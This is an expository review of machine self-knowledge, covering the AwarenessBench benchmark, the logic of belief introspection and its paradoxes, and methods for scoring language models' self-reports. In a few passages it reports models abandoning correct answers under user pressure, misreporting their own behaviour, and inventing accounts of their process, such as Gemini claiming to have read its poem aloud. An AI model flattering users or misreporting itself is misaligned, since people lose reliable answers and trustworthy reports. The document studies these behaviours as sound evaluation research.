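Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, derive the four categories by asking whether the target is inside the system and whether it is an agent. The system itself is an internal agent, its thinking is internal but not an agent, other people are external agents, and the surroundings are external and not agents. The paper includes a proof that every target falls into exactly one category, but the proof assumes that both questions always have a definite yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't help decide whether "Do I know enough to answer this?" is about the system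 or about its thinking. Li and colleagues had already acknowledged in the earlier review that the overlap between metacognition and self-awareness depends on how researchers set up their study. They also accepted that situational awareness can include internal readings such as processor load, so the distinction between inside and outside is also unclear.

AwarenessBench, which appeared in September 2026, turns the scheme into 14,381 test items covering 15 functions. Seven of the functions belong to metacognition or self-awareness:

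- *Meta-monitoring*: the model solves a puzzle with 8 to 12 stated conditions, at least one of them irrelevant, and lists the conditions it used.
- *Meta-evaluation*: it answers a very hard question and states its confidence in the answer.
- *Meta-reporting*: it rates itself on 18 statements from a questionnaire about human metacognition.
- *Knowledge boundary*: it answers a hard question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows how to solve it.
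- *Minimal self*: it answers questions about what it is and can do, such as whether it needs three meals a day.
- *Self-recognition*: it distinguishes its own continuation of a text from a human's.
- *Self-image*: it answers a personal question, such as its favourite ice cream flavour, ten times, and scores well if the answers agree.

The meta-evaluation and knowledge boundary tests use the same 453 questions, with the model giving a percentage in the first and a yes or no in the second. Yet meta-evaluation counts as metacognition and knowledge boundary as self-awareness.

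Li and colleagues tested 18 models released between March 2024 and August 2025, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The overall score, which averages the four category scores on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 45.8 to 66.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (64.2) and GPT-5 Thinking (63.6). Thirty-six people took a shortened version with 153 questions. Engineers averaged 66.7, doctoral students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7, while the best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9.

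The lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18.1 per cent on metacognition and by 50.6 per cent on self-awareness, but the median model beat the best human result on social awareness by 26.9 per cent. The 2025 review by Li and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse, rating language models high on metacognition and low on social awareness.

The gap in self-awareness is less certain than it looks, because the human score depends on 15 questions about knowledge limits and an assumed perfect score for self-recognition. Li and colleagues left self-recognition out of the human test because all three participants in a pilot had got everything right, and they gave every human a score of 100 for it. They also left out minimal self and self-image, because those questions don't transfer to people.

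Several of the tests also reward something other than self-knowledge. Anyone who can solve a meta-monitoring puzzle can say which conditions it requires without observing their own reasoning. In meta-reporting, Li and colleagues treat a high self-rating as a sign of good metacognition, which favours a model that has only learned to describe itself favourably. On knowledge boundary, a model gets credit for saying "no" to a question it answered wrongly, so a model that gets 40 per cent right could score 60 by always saying "no".

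The self-image score is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. If a model says "vanilla" seven times and "chocolate" three times, it gets 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that says "vanilla" all ten times gets the maximum score of 1, as does a model that says all ten times that it doesn't eat, although only the second model's answer is true. The score also depends on how much randomness the testers allow in the model's answers.

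### Is there a ladder?

The schemes are useful for different jobs, and each one groups together some things that a tester may need to keep apart:

| Scheme | Sorts by | Useful for | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neisser | Source of the information | Noticing that a system lacks a whole source of self-knowledge | Identity, abilities and character, which all belong to the conceptual self |
| Lewis and colleagues | What the system learns while running | Choosing what to build into an adaptive system | A forecast of the system's own behaviour and a forecast of its surroundings |
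| Nelson and Narens | Which process contains a model of the other | Tracing how self-knowledge changes behaviour | Reading one's own state and guessing from the difficulty of the task |
| Dehaene and colleagues | Availability to the whole system, and self-monitoring | Looking for mechanisms inside a brain or network | Knowledge of one's skills, errors and confidence, which are all C2 |
| Li and colleagues | What the awareness is about | Organizing a large set of tests | Metacognition and self-awareness, when the question is what the system knows |

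In two of the schemes, a higher level does depend on a lower one. The engineers' higher levels need stimulus awareness, and Nelson and Narens's meta level needs an object level. These dependences follow almost directly from the definitions, since a system that receives no input can't learn anything about itself, and monitoring requires something to monitor. Neither implies that the lower level must work well. A model that gets every question wrong, but correctly reports each time that it doesn't know the answer, has excellent monitoring despite a poor object level.

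The review by Li and colleagues gives two conflicting orders. In a caption, metacognition gives rise to the other three forms of awareness, but in the text, self-awareness supplies the information that metacognition needs. The review's ratings fit neither order. Self-driving cars are rated "high" for situational awareness and "no" for everything else, including metacognition, while language models are rated "high" for metacognition but "low" for self-awareness.

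A system can also pass a high level and fail a lower one. A chatbot that chooses between a quick method and a slow one by tracking how well each has been working has a form of meta-self-awareness, but it has very little time awareness if it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. In AwarenessBench, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on all 15 functions, and scores for meta-monitoring and self-image tended to fall as the overall score rose. These results are only weak evidence against ordering the levels as a ladder, because the functions use different scoring rules. Random guessing earns about 17 on some and 50 on others, so a low score may reflect the test as much as the model.

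An evaluator therefore has to test each kind of self-knowledge separately, and it is most practical to divide them by what one would ask the system. The working division from here on has six kinds:

- *Identity*: which system it is and in what circumstances it is running.
- *Knowledge gaps*: what it knows and what it doesn't.
- *Abilities*: which tasks it would succeed at.
- *Behaviour*: how it tends to act.
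- *Intentions and reasons*: what it is going to do, and why it did what it did.
- *Internal states*: what is happening inside it now.

These six kinds come from the lists by McCarthy, Schubert and the DARPA workshop, with some items merged and one, reasons, added. McCarthy's habits fall under behaviour, and reasons are grouped with intentions because both concern why a system acts. The division is for convenience, and the order isn't meant to imply that some kinds are higher, harder or necessary for the others. One answer can involve several kinds. For example, a model that declines to translate a letter because it doesn't know Finnish reports a knowledge gap, a missing ability and a reason.

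## Writing a system's beliefs about its own beliefs in logic

The most direct way to give a system self-knowledge of any of these kinds is to write it as sentences in a formal language and store them with the system's other beliefs. "I can't climb stairs" is easy to store. A knowledge gap is harder because it is a missing sentence. A designer can't list every missing sentence in advance, so the system has to work out for itself what it doesn't believe.

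### A belief operator and two rules

Logicians write B in front of a sentence to mean that the system believes it. If On(dotted, black) means that the dotted block is on the black block, then B On(dotted, black) means that the system believes this. Repeating the B gives a second-order belief: BB On(dotted, black) means that the system believes that it believes it. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, uses a block-stacking robot to show why this matters. In a slightly altered version of his example, the robot stores three sentences:

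On(black, floor)

On(dotted, black)

∀x∀y (On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x))

The third means that if one thing is on another, the second is not on the first. Suppose for now that the robot believes exactly what follows from these three sentences, and that it also obeys two rules, in which φ stands for any sentence:

Positive introspection: Bφ → BBφ

Negative introspection: ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ

Under the first rule, a system that believes something also believes that it believes it. Under the second, a system that doesn't believe something believes that it doesn't.

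If someone asks whether the dotted block is on the black one, the robot finds the sentence in its store. It believes the sentence and, by positive introspection, believes that it believes it. It has no stored sentence about whether the black block is on the dotted one, but the second and third sentences together imply that it isn't, so the robot believes this too.

Now a user brings in a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. Nothing in the store implies that the striped block is on the floor, and nothing implies that it isn't. Negative introspection turns these two absences into beliefs:

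B¬B On(striped, floor)

B¬B¬On(striped, floor)

The robot now believes that it has no view either way, and a planning program can use that belief to make the robot ask where the block is. Without the rule, the robot would be just as ignorant, but it couldn't reason from its ignorance.

Some logicians write K, for "knows", instead of B. The main difference is that a known sentence has to be true, while a belief can be false.

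### A routine that stops

No real system believes everything its beliefs imply. Under the usual semantics for B, however, a system believes φ exactly when φ holds in every world it considers possible. Logically equivalent sentences hold in the same worlds, so the system must believe both or neither, even if proving them equivalent takes hundreds of pages. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. Negative introspection requires even more, because the system must also recognize when a sentence does not follow from its beliefs. In a logic with "every" and "some", no program can always do this. A program can search for a proof and stop when it finds one, but if there is no proof, it may search forever.

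Schubert avoids this by defining belief through a limited computation. In the model he developed with Aaron Kaplan, a system has two routines: TELL, which stores sentences, and ASK, which tries to answer questions from them. ASK may do a lot of work, but it always has to finish. To find out whether it knows that φ, the system runs ASK on φ and concludes "I know that φ" if the result is YES, or "I don't know that φ" if the result is NO.

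Schubert's examples show roughly where the limit should lie. Most people would say they already believe that Copenhagen is north of Rome, even if they have never thought about it and need a moment to compare the two cities. Hardly anyone already believes that 4567 is prime, although it follows from arithmetic they know. A system can also come to know something by thinking for longer. Schubert imagines a robot that doesn't immediately know whether 76543 is prime, then works it out. Its earlier "I don't know" was correct at the time, so a system that stores such answers should also store when it gave them.

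His group's reasoning system, EPILOG, could answer such questions. When a user asked whether it believed it was not human, it replied that it did and added that it was a computer system. It inferred the answer rather than following a script, though the user had to type the question in EPILOG's logical language.

### The missed calls and Bill's number

A NO from ASK means that the system doesn't believe a statement, but the statement may still be true. The simulated agent ME went further and concluded from a NO that a statement about food was false. Schubert calls this strategy "extremely hazardous". He gives the example of a robot left at home whose owner returns and asks whether anyone phoned. ASK finds no record of a call, but the robot may have been out of earshot when the phone rang.

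The robot needs to reason about how it would have found out. Let C mean that a call came and E mean that the robot was conscious and within earshot the whole time. The argument is then:

1. (C ∧ E) → BC. If a call had come and the robot had been there to hear it, it would now believe that one came, since it remembers such things for at least several days.
2. E. The robot keeps a record of where it was and when it was conscious.
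3. ¬BC. ASK returned NO.
4. Therefore ¬C. There was no call.

If the robot spent an hour charging in the basement, the second premise fails and the right answer is "I don't know". The first premise has the same form as McCarthy's sentence about noticing a low battery. It can also be false, for instance if the robot's microphone is broken, but because the robot has stated what it relied on, someone can find the mistake. Schubert thinks the same pattern could explain how we know that cats don't have wings. Few people have stored that sentence, but they know the main body parts of familiar animals and don't know of any wings on cats.

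His second example concerns what it takes to know someone's phone number. An obvious way to write "I know Bill's number" is:

∃x Know(ME, has-phone-number(Bill, x))

This means that there is something which the system knows to be Bill's number. But suppose that all it has stored is that Bill has the easiest phone number, and it has no idea which number that is. The formula still comes out true, because "the easiest phone number" can take the place of x. The system would conclude that it could call Bill, and then have nothing to dial. Schubert's version is:

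(∃subst x) Know(ME, has-phone-number(Bill, 'x'))

Here the system has to replace x with actual characters, such as 123-4567, so the description no longer qualifies. Sums need a similar restriction, because "123 + 321 = 123 + 321" is true but doesn't give the user the total they asked for, 444.

A related mistake goes in the other direction, inferring too much knowledge from a fact about the world. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy imagines two safes that happen to have the same combination, 45-25-17. Pat knows the first safe's combination. Ordinary logic lets us replace any term with an equal one, so it would follow that Pat knows the second safe's combination, which may well be false. McCarthy's remedy is to use separate terms for a thing and the concept of it. Pat's knowledge then involves the concept of the first safe's combination, which differs from the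 concept of the second's even though the digits are the same.

### Proving that the answer isn't there

When ASK returns NO, the system has only failed to find the answer within the limit. McCarthy points out that a robot in front of a locked safe needs to know more than this. More thinking might help if the robot just hasn't worked out the combination yet, but if it can conclude that no amount of thinking will produce the combination, it should go and look for it elsewhere. People draw such conclusions easily. Someone asked whether the President is standing or sitting right now will say that they don't know, and won't try harder if told to.

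A reasoner can prove that it doesn't know an answer by finding two possibilities that fit everything it knows but give different answers. *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1990) discusses a puzzle in which someone chooses two whole numbers between 2 and 99 and tells Mr P only their product. If the product is 52, the numbers could be 2 and 26 or 4 and 13. Both pairs fit what Mr P has heard, so he can prove that he doesn't know the numbers. In the full puzzle, Mr S knows only the sum, and the two men work out the numbers from each other's statements about what they don't know.

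This is harder when the proof has to cover everything that a system believes. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a system that proved that any sentence did not follow from its beliefs would also prove that they are consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. McCarthy avoided this problem by using another of Gödel's ideas, *relative consistency*. The system proves only that if its beliefs are consistent, the sentence doesn't follow from them.

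Suppose that none of a robot's beliefs connects the President's posture with anything else. In any situation where all its beliefs are true, changing only whether the President is sitting leaves them all true. So if the robot's beliefs are consistent, they can all be true whether the President is sitting or standing, and neither answer follows from them. McCarthy wanted such proofs so that the robot could then look for the information elsewhere.

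The "if" matters because McCarthy thought people undoubtedly have some contradictory beliefs. He proposed that a system should first pick out the beliefs relevant to the question and then look for the two possibilities using only those beliefs. But the system has to guess which beliefs are relevant. A robot that overlooks its belief that the President is now giving a speech at a lectern will wrongly conclude that it has no basis for an answer.

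### Autoepistemic logic and only knowing

Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, asked what an ideally rational agent would conclude from what it believes and what it doesn't believe. He called the result *autoepistemic logic*. His best-known example is "If I had an elder brother I'd know it." If b stands for "I have an elder brother" and B for "I believe that", the whole theory is one sentence, b → Bb.

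The agent's beliefs should follow from the theory together with an accurate account of what the agent believes and doesn't believe. But that account depends on the beliefs, which are what we are trying to find. Moore's solution is to consider a complete set of beliefs, E, and check whether it reproduces itself. For a theory T, E is a *stable expansion* if

E = the consequences of T ∪ {Bφ : φ ∈ E} ∪ {¬Bφ : φ ∉ E}

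The second set adds Bφ for every sentence in E, and the third adds ¬Bφ for every sentence outside it.

In the brother theory, suppose first that b is in E. We then add Bb, but the theory only lets us infer Bb from b, not b from Bb, so b doesn't follow and E doesn't reproduce itself. Now suppose that b is not in E. We add ¬Bb, and since the agent would believe it had an elder brother if it had one, ¬b follows. This set does reproduce itself. The theory therefore has exactly one stable expansion, in which the agent believes that it has no elder brother. If the agent later learns that it has one, we add b to the theory and the old conclusion no longer follows. This can't happen in ordinary logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

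Small changes to the sentence give very different results:

| Theory | In words | Stable expansions |
|---|---|---|
| b → Bb | If I had an elder brother, I would believe it | One, with the belief that I have none |
| Bb → b | If I believe I have an elder brother, I have one | Two, one with the belief that I have a brother and one with no opinion |
| ¬Bb → b | If I don't believe I have an elder brother, I have one | None |

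The second theory is a problem for anyone designing a self-model, because in one of its expansions the agent believes it has a brother only because it believes so. Gelfond (1987), in *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories*, identified a class of theories that always have exactly one stable expansion. Roughly, a designer can arrange the sentences of such a theory in layers, so that each layer depends only on beliefs settled below it. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic*, instead let the logic leave open whether the agent believes certain sentences.

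In Moore's approach, working out which expansions a theory has requires reasoning outside the logic. Levesque's *All I Know* allowed this kind of reasoning inside the logic by adding an operator, O, where Oφ means that φ is *all* the system believes. We can't tell from B On(dotted, black) whether the robot also has beliefs about the striped block, but we can prove from O On(dotted, black) that it doesn't believe the striped block is on the floor. Bφ requires φ to hold in every world the system considers possible. Oφ also requires the system to consider every world in which φ holds possible, so it rules out only the worlds in which φ is false.

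The 1990 journal version of *All I know* relates the operator to Moore's stable expansions. For example, if all the agent believes is b → Bb, it follows that the agent believes it has no elder brother.

Both logics describe an agent that draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, so they bring back the problem that Schubert's routine was meant to avoid. Rosati (2000) proved that even without "every" and "some", reasoning about only knowing is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, even a program that could instantly solve any ordinary logic puzzle would still face a hard search. A designer can use these logics to specify what a system ought to conclude about its own ignorance, but for large sets of beliefs the system will usually need a faster method.

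### A sentence about itself

B and O are operators, so they go in front of sentences. This makes it impossible to write "Some of my beliefs are false", because that sentence refers to beliefs in general without giving any of them. To write it, the designer has to turn B into a predicate, an ordinary property that applies to the names of sentences:

∃x (B(x) ∧ ¬True(x))

Predicates would also let the robot store one sentence, "I know nothing about the striped block," instead of a separate sentence for every place where the block might be. But Bolander shows that this sentence leads to a contradiction. The sentence is itself about the striped block, so if the robot knows it, the robot knows something about the block and the sentence is false. Yet whatever the robot knows must be true. Once the robot has derived a contradiction, standard logic lets it prove anything, including that every block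 is on every other.

One could repair this case by defining "about" more carefully. The logician Richard Montague showed in 1963 that the problem is general. A language that includes basic arithmetic can use numbers as codes for its own sentences. It is then possible to construct a sentence, β, that is provably equivalent to the statement that the system doesn't know β:

β ↔ ¬K(β)

Montague needed only rules that seem harmless for knowledge. What the system knows is true, and the system knows this about itself. It knows logic and basic arithmetic, and if it knows both φ and φ → ψ, it knows ψ. In Bolander's slightly simplified version, the contradiction takes three steps:

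1. Suppose the system knows β. Then β is true. But β is equivalent to the system's not knowing β, so it doesn't know β. The supposition contradicts itself, so the system does not know β.
2. The system knows every fact used in step 1 and can follow the argument. It therefore knows that it doesn't know β.
3. It also knows that "I don't know β" is equivalent to β. So it knows β, which contradicts step 1.

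Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that the problem remains if we replace knowledge with belief, which needn't be true. He dropped the rule that whatever the system believes is true, but kept the rule that the system believes this about its own beliefs. The reasoning in steps 2 and 3 still holds, so the system believes β and also believes that it doesn't believe β. By positive introspection, it believes that it does believe β. These last two beliefs contradict each other, which another of Thomason's rules forbids.

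The easiest of Thomason's rules to give up is that the system believes all its beliefs are true, since a modest system could reject this. Bolander therefore proved a further result that uses negative introspection instead. Let β be a sentence equivalent to "the system doesn't believe β", and suppose the system believes β. Then it also believes that it doesn't believe β. By positive introspection, it believes that it does believe β. The system can't have contradictory beliefs, so it doesn't believe β after all. By negative introspection, it then believes that it doesn't believe β. This belief is equivalent to β, so the system believes β, which is a contradiction.

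| Rule | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system believes is true | Yes | No | No |
| The system believes that what it believes is true | Yes | Yes | No |
| It believes the theorems of logic and basic arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If it believes φ and φ → ψ, it believes ψ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never believes both a sentence and its negation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Positive introspection | No | Yes | Yes |
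| Negative introspection | No | No | Yes |

Bolander's result is the most troubling for a self-model because it assumes nothing about whether the system's beliefs are true. Even a system that is wrong about everything in the outside world runs into the contradiction if it has complete knowledge of its own beliefs.

### Ways out

Many researchers went back to treating B as an operator, which applies to sentences rather than to their names. This blocks the usual construction of β, but the system can no longer make general statements about its beliefs. The same contradictions also return if the designer adds enough machinery for coding sentences and substituting one into another.

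In 1988, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque kept the predicate but limited the rules to *regular* sentences, in which "believes" or "knows" applies only to particular, named regular sentences. "I know that I don't know that the striped block is on the floor" is regular, but "Some of my beliefs are false" is not. They proved that Montague's rules, and also Thomason's, are consistent under this restriction. Bolander objects that an operator could already express every regular sentence, so the restriction gives up the main reason for having a predicate. He instead draws a graph with arrows from each sentence to the sentences it refers to. A sentence is self-referential if the arrows lead from it back to itself. He uses these graphs to find much larger classes of sentences to which the rules can apply without contradiction.

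The third option is to weaken the rules. Bolander notes that with only the rules about theorems and consequences, an agent can still draw some useful conclusions from what it knows. Schubert's routine gives up the rule about consequences, because ASK stops before it has followed every chain of reasoning. The three proofs therefore don't apply to the routine as they stand, though this doesn't show that a system using it will never contradict itself. That risk is probably acceptable for a household robot, because it has little reason to think about β and a designer can make sure that one contradiction doesn't spread to everything else.

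### Systems that don't store their beliefs as sentences

A system built in Schubert's way is right about its own beliefs by design, because it believes whatever ASK can retrieve. When it runs ASK on a sentence and reports the result, the report is correct at that moment, and anyone can check it by reading the stored sentences and running the routine again. The beliefs themselves may still be false. The robot may be right that it believes the dotted block is on the black one even though somebody has moved the block, and it may be wrong about having been within earshot of the phone.

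The guarantee depends on having stored sentences and a routine that determines what counts as a belief. McCarthy distinguished programs that store their beliefs as sentences from machines whose beliefs are only implicit in their state. A language model holds what it learned in training implicitly in its weights, so a program can't search a list and find that a sentence is missing. The closest equivalent to ASK is to question the model, and the answer may change with the wording.

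In Schubert's design, the system answers "Do you know whether 4567 is prime?" by running ASK on "Is 4567 prime?" For a language model, these are two different prompts. It may answer the question about its knowledge by first trying to work out whether 4567 is prime, especially if it reasons step by step, but nothing in its construction ensures this. It could call 4567 prime when asked directly but deny knowing when asked whether it knows, or say that it knows and then get the answer wrong. A designer can build positive and negative introspection into a database, but only experiments can show how often each holds in a language model.

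## How to test a claim of self-knowledge

A language model has no stored sentences that a tester can read, so the tester has to measure a fact about the model, ask the model about it, and compare the answer with the measurement. The tester also has to find out who else could have given the same answer, because a correct answer need not come from anything inside the model.

### The procedure

Chatbots sometimes give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict when they will do this, as part of a larger study of self-prediction. The test follows steps that suit almost any claim of self-knowledge:

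1. State the claim so that it can turn out false. "The model knows that it gives in to users" is too vague. "The model can tell in which school subjects it gives in most often" is precise enough.
2. Measure the fact without asking the system about itself. Blandfort and Pawar objected to a model's correct answers in each subject and counted how often it dropped them. Such counts are noisy. If the true rate is 50 per cent and the tester makes ten attempts, the measured rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, so even perfect self-knowledge would not earn a perfect score. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate the best score that the noise allows, and leave out cases where the rates are too noisy or hardly vary.
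3. Ask the system, in a separate conversation so that it can't read the answer off its earlier replies. Since the wording matters, the tester should choose it on one set of cases and run the real test on another.
4. Score the answers.
5. Compare the score with those of control predictors, which answer the same question without access to the system under test.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, answer the same ten questions and say how likely each answer is to be right. Both get the same six right. All the figures in this table are invented:

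| Question | Topic | Result | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital city | Right | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | Capital city | Right | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | Capital city | Right | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | Capital city | Right | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | Capital city | Right | 60% | 90% |
| 6 | Small-town mayor | Right | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | Small-town mayor | Wrong | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | Small-town mayor | Wrong | 60% | 40% |
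| 9 | Small-town mayor | Wrong | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | Small-town mayor | Wrong | 60% | 40% |

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a formula that first groups together all the answers with the same forecast. If group j has N_j answers, a forecast of f_j and a share c_j of right answers, and there are N answers in all, then

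C = (1/N) Σ N_j (f_j − c_j)²

and 0 is perfect. A has a single group, with a forecast of 0.6 and 6 of 10 right, so C = 0. B was right every time it said 90 per cent, but only once in the five times it said 40 per cent, so C = [5(0.9 − 1)² + 5(0.4 − 0.2)²] / 10 = 0.025.

The *Brier score* compares each forecast f with its own result c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (f − c)²

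A lower score is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50 per cent. A scores [6(0.6 − 1)² + 4(0.6 − 0)²] / 10 = 0.24. B scores [5(0.9 − 1)² + (0.4 − 1)² + 4(0.4 − 0)²] / 10 = 0.105.

*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones. The easiest way to compute it is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher forecast, with ties counting half:

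AUROC = (pairs in the correct order + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. B has 20 pairs in the correct order and 4 ties, which each count as half, so its AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92.

*Skill* compares the system with a rule that always gives the most common answer. Count a forecast above 50 per cent as "I'll get this right" and one below as "I'll get this wrong". If a is the share of these predictions that come true, and m is the share that the rule gets,

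Skill = (a − m) / (1 − m)

Here the rule always predicts success, so m = 0.6. A makes the same predictions, so its skill is 0. B is right nine times out of ten, so its skill is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.75. The rule can be hard to beat. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes number sequences with an even number 80 per cent of the time. Anyone who always predicts "even" will be right that often, and the paper counts it as a failure if the model's predictions about itself do no better.

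| Score | Perfect | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (C) | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Skill | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its constant forecast doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Real models also give constant forecasts. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give in to an objection, it answered 0 per cent for every subject, which was false.

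A forecaster can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who gets 60 per cent of questions right and states 90 per cent confidence in every right answer and 80 per cent in every wrong one. Her forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so her AUROC is 1, but she is badly overconfident. Her Brier score is 0.262, worse than A's. Because the Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, a tester should also report each of them separately alongside it.

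Fleming and Lau also warn against asking for only one overall rating, such as "How good is your memory, from 1 to 10?" A rating can be too high because the person is boastful or because they can't tell when their memory fails, and a single number can't distinguish the two. Even AUROC can be misleading, because it tends to be higher on easier tasks. Two systems with different success rates can differ in AUROC even if they are equally good at monitoring themselves.

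### Three controls

Someone who has never used B could look at the ten questions, guess 80 per cent for the capitals and 30 per cent for the mayors, and get exactly the same four scores as B. B's scores therefore don't establish self-knowledge, since B may just have learned that questions about small-town mayors are hard. Only question 6 could have shown more, because B knew that mayor. But B gave it the same 40 per cent as the mayors it didn't know, so its AUROC on the mayor questions alone is 0.5.

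*Predicting from the input alone* is the systematic version of this guess. The tester trains a simple classifier on the questions and past results, without access to the system's activations. If the classifier does as well as the system, the system's success doesn't show that it used anything beyond the question. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied this control to an earlier experiment in which the prompt contradicted something a model knew, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The original experimenters had computed from the model's activations how strongly it held on to its own belief, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class after seeing some examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time. A classifier that received only the input codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right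 50 per cent of the time. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 48 and 57 per cent.

*Asking about AI systems in general* means giving the same model the same question with "you" replaced by "a capable AI assistant". If these answers are as accurate as the model's answers about itself, the model may be drawing on what it has read about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar scored both kinds of answer by their correlation with measured behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions scored only 0.24 for themselves and 0.28 for AI agents in general.

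This control can't show much when models behave alike, because a correct answer about models in general is then correct about each of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in which subjects models find hard was specific to the individual model. For some tests of whether models follow a company's policies while acting as agents, the figure was about 97 per cent. A tester should make this estimate first, to find out whether the model has anything specific to know about itself.

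*Asking another model about this one* controls for evidence that anybody could learn from. The tester gives the target and a second model the same record of the target's past behaviour, often by fine-tuning both on it, and then asks both to predict what the target will do in new cases. If the target predicts itself better than the second model does, the shared record can't fully explain its accuracy.

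One way to misread the result is to conclude too quickly that the target has no special knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to predict from a target model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, and compared them with classifiers that used another model's activations for the same question. Over all the questions, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones, so a signal about one was usually a signal about the other. On the questions where only one model was right, the target's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent on facts and none in mathematics. This shows that the activations contain some private information about factual knowledge, but not that the model can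 report it.

The other mistake is to conclude too quickly that the target has introspected. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) discusses the objection that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. The target could therefore predict its own behavior better than another model does just because the predictor and the system being predicted have the same tendencies. The comparison is more convincing if the other model is closely related to the target.

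### How much to demand

Researchers disagree about which of these controls a self-report must pass to count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the least demanding definition, which requires only that the report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link that state to the report.

This still excludes a lot. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It had no way to do that, and they conclude it was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

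They do accept some reports about *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The network gives each possible next fragment of text a score, z. The software then picks a fragment at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the highest-scoring fragment, and at a high temperature it picks lower-scoring fragments more often.

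Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and judged that its temperature was low because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the style, and the model inferred the temperature from the style, so a causal chain runs from the setting to the report.

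Their best reason for accepting this is that people may do much the same. On some accounts of introspection, we know our own minds largely by observing and interpreting our own behavior, as we do with other people's. If so, a definition that rules out such inferences would exclude much of what people call introspection in themselves.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with the case of a sleeping patient. An experimenter takes his temperature, wakes him, shows him the thermometer and asks whether he has a fever. His answer is accurate, and his body temperature caused it, but he has not introspected, because he relied on a thermometer that anyone in the room could have read.

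Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that introspection must give information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a model's weights and unlimited computing power could eventually work out anything about it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easier to test, in which a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can get at it through its internal states but an observer who sees only the text going in and out can't reliably recover it.

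Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or one in no specified style, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

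In a second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They showed each sentence and a description of its prompt to all four models, and asked whether the temperature had been high or low. The model that had written a sentence judged its temperature no more accurately than the other models did, and neither the writer nor the others did better than chance.

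This result counts more clearly against the models than against Comșa and Shanahan's definition. Reports no better than chance also fail the accuracy requirement, and Comșa and Shanahan had said that Gemini was not always right. Temperature is also an unusually hard case for privileged access. The setting takes effect only after the network has computed its scores, so information about it reaches the network only through the output words, which everyone else can read too. A model that fails here could still have privileged access to something that its activations do contain.

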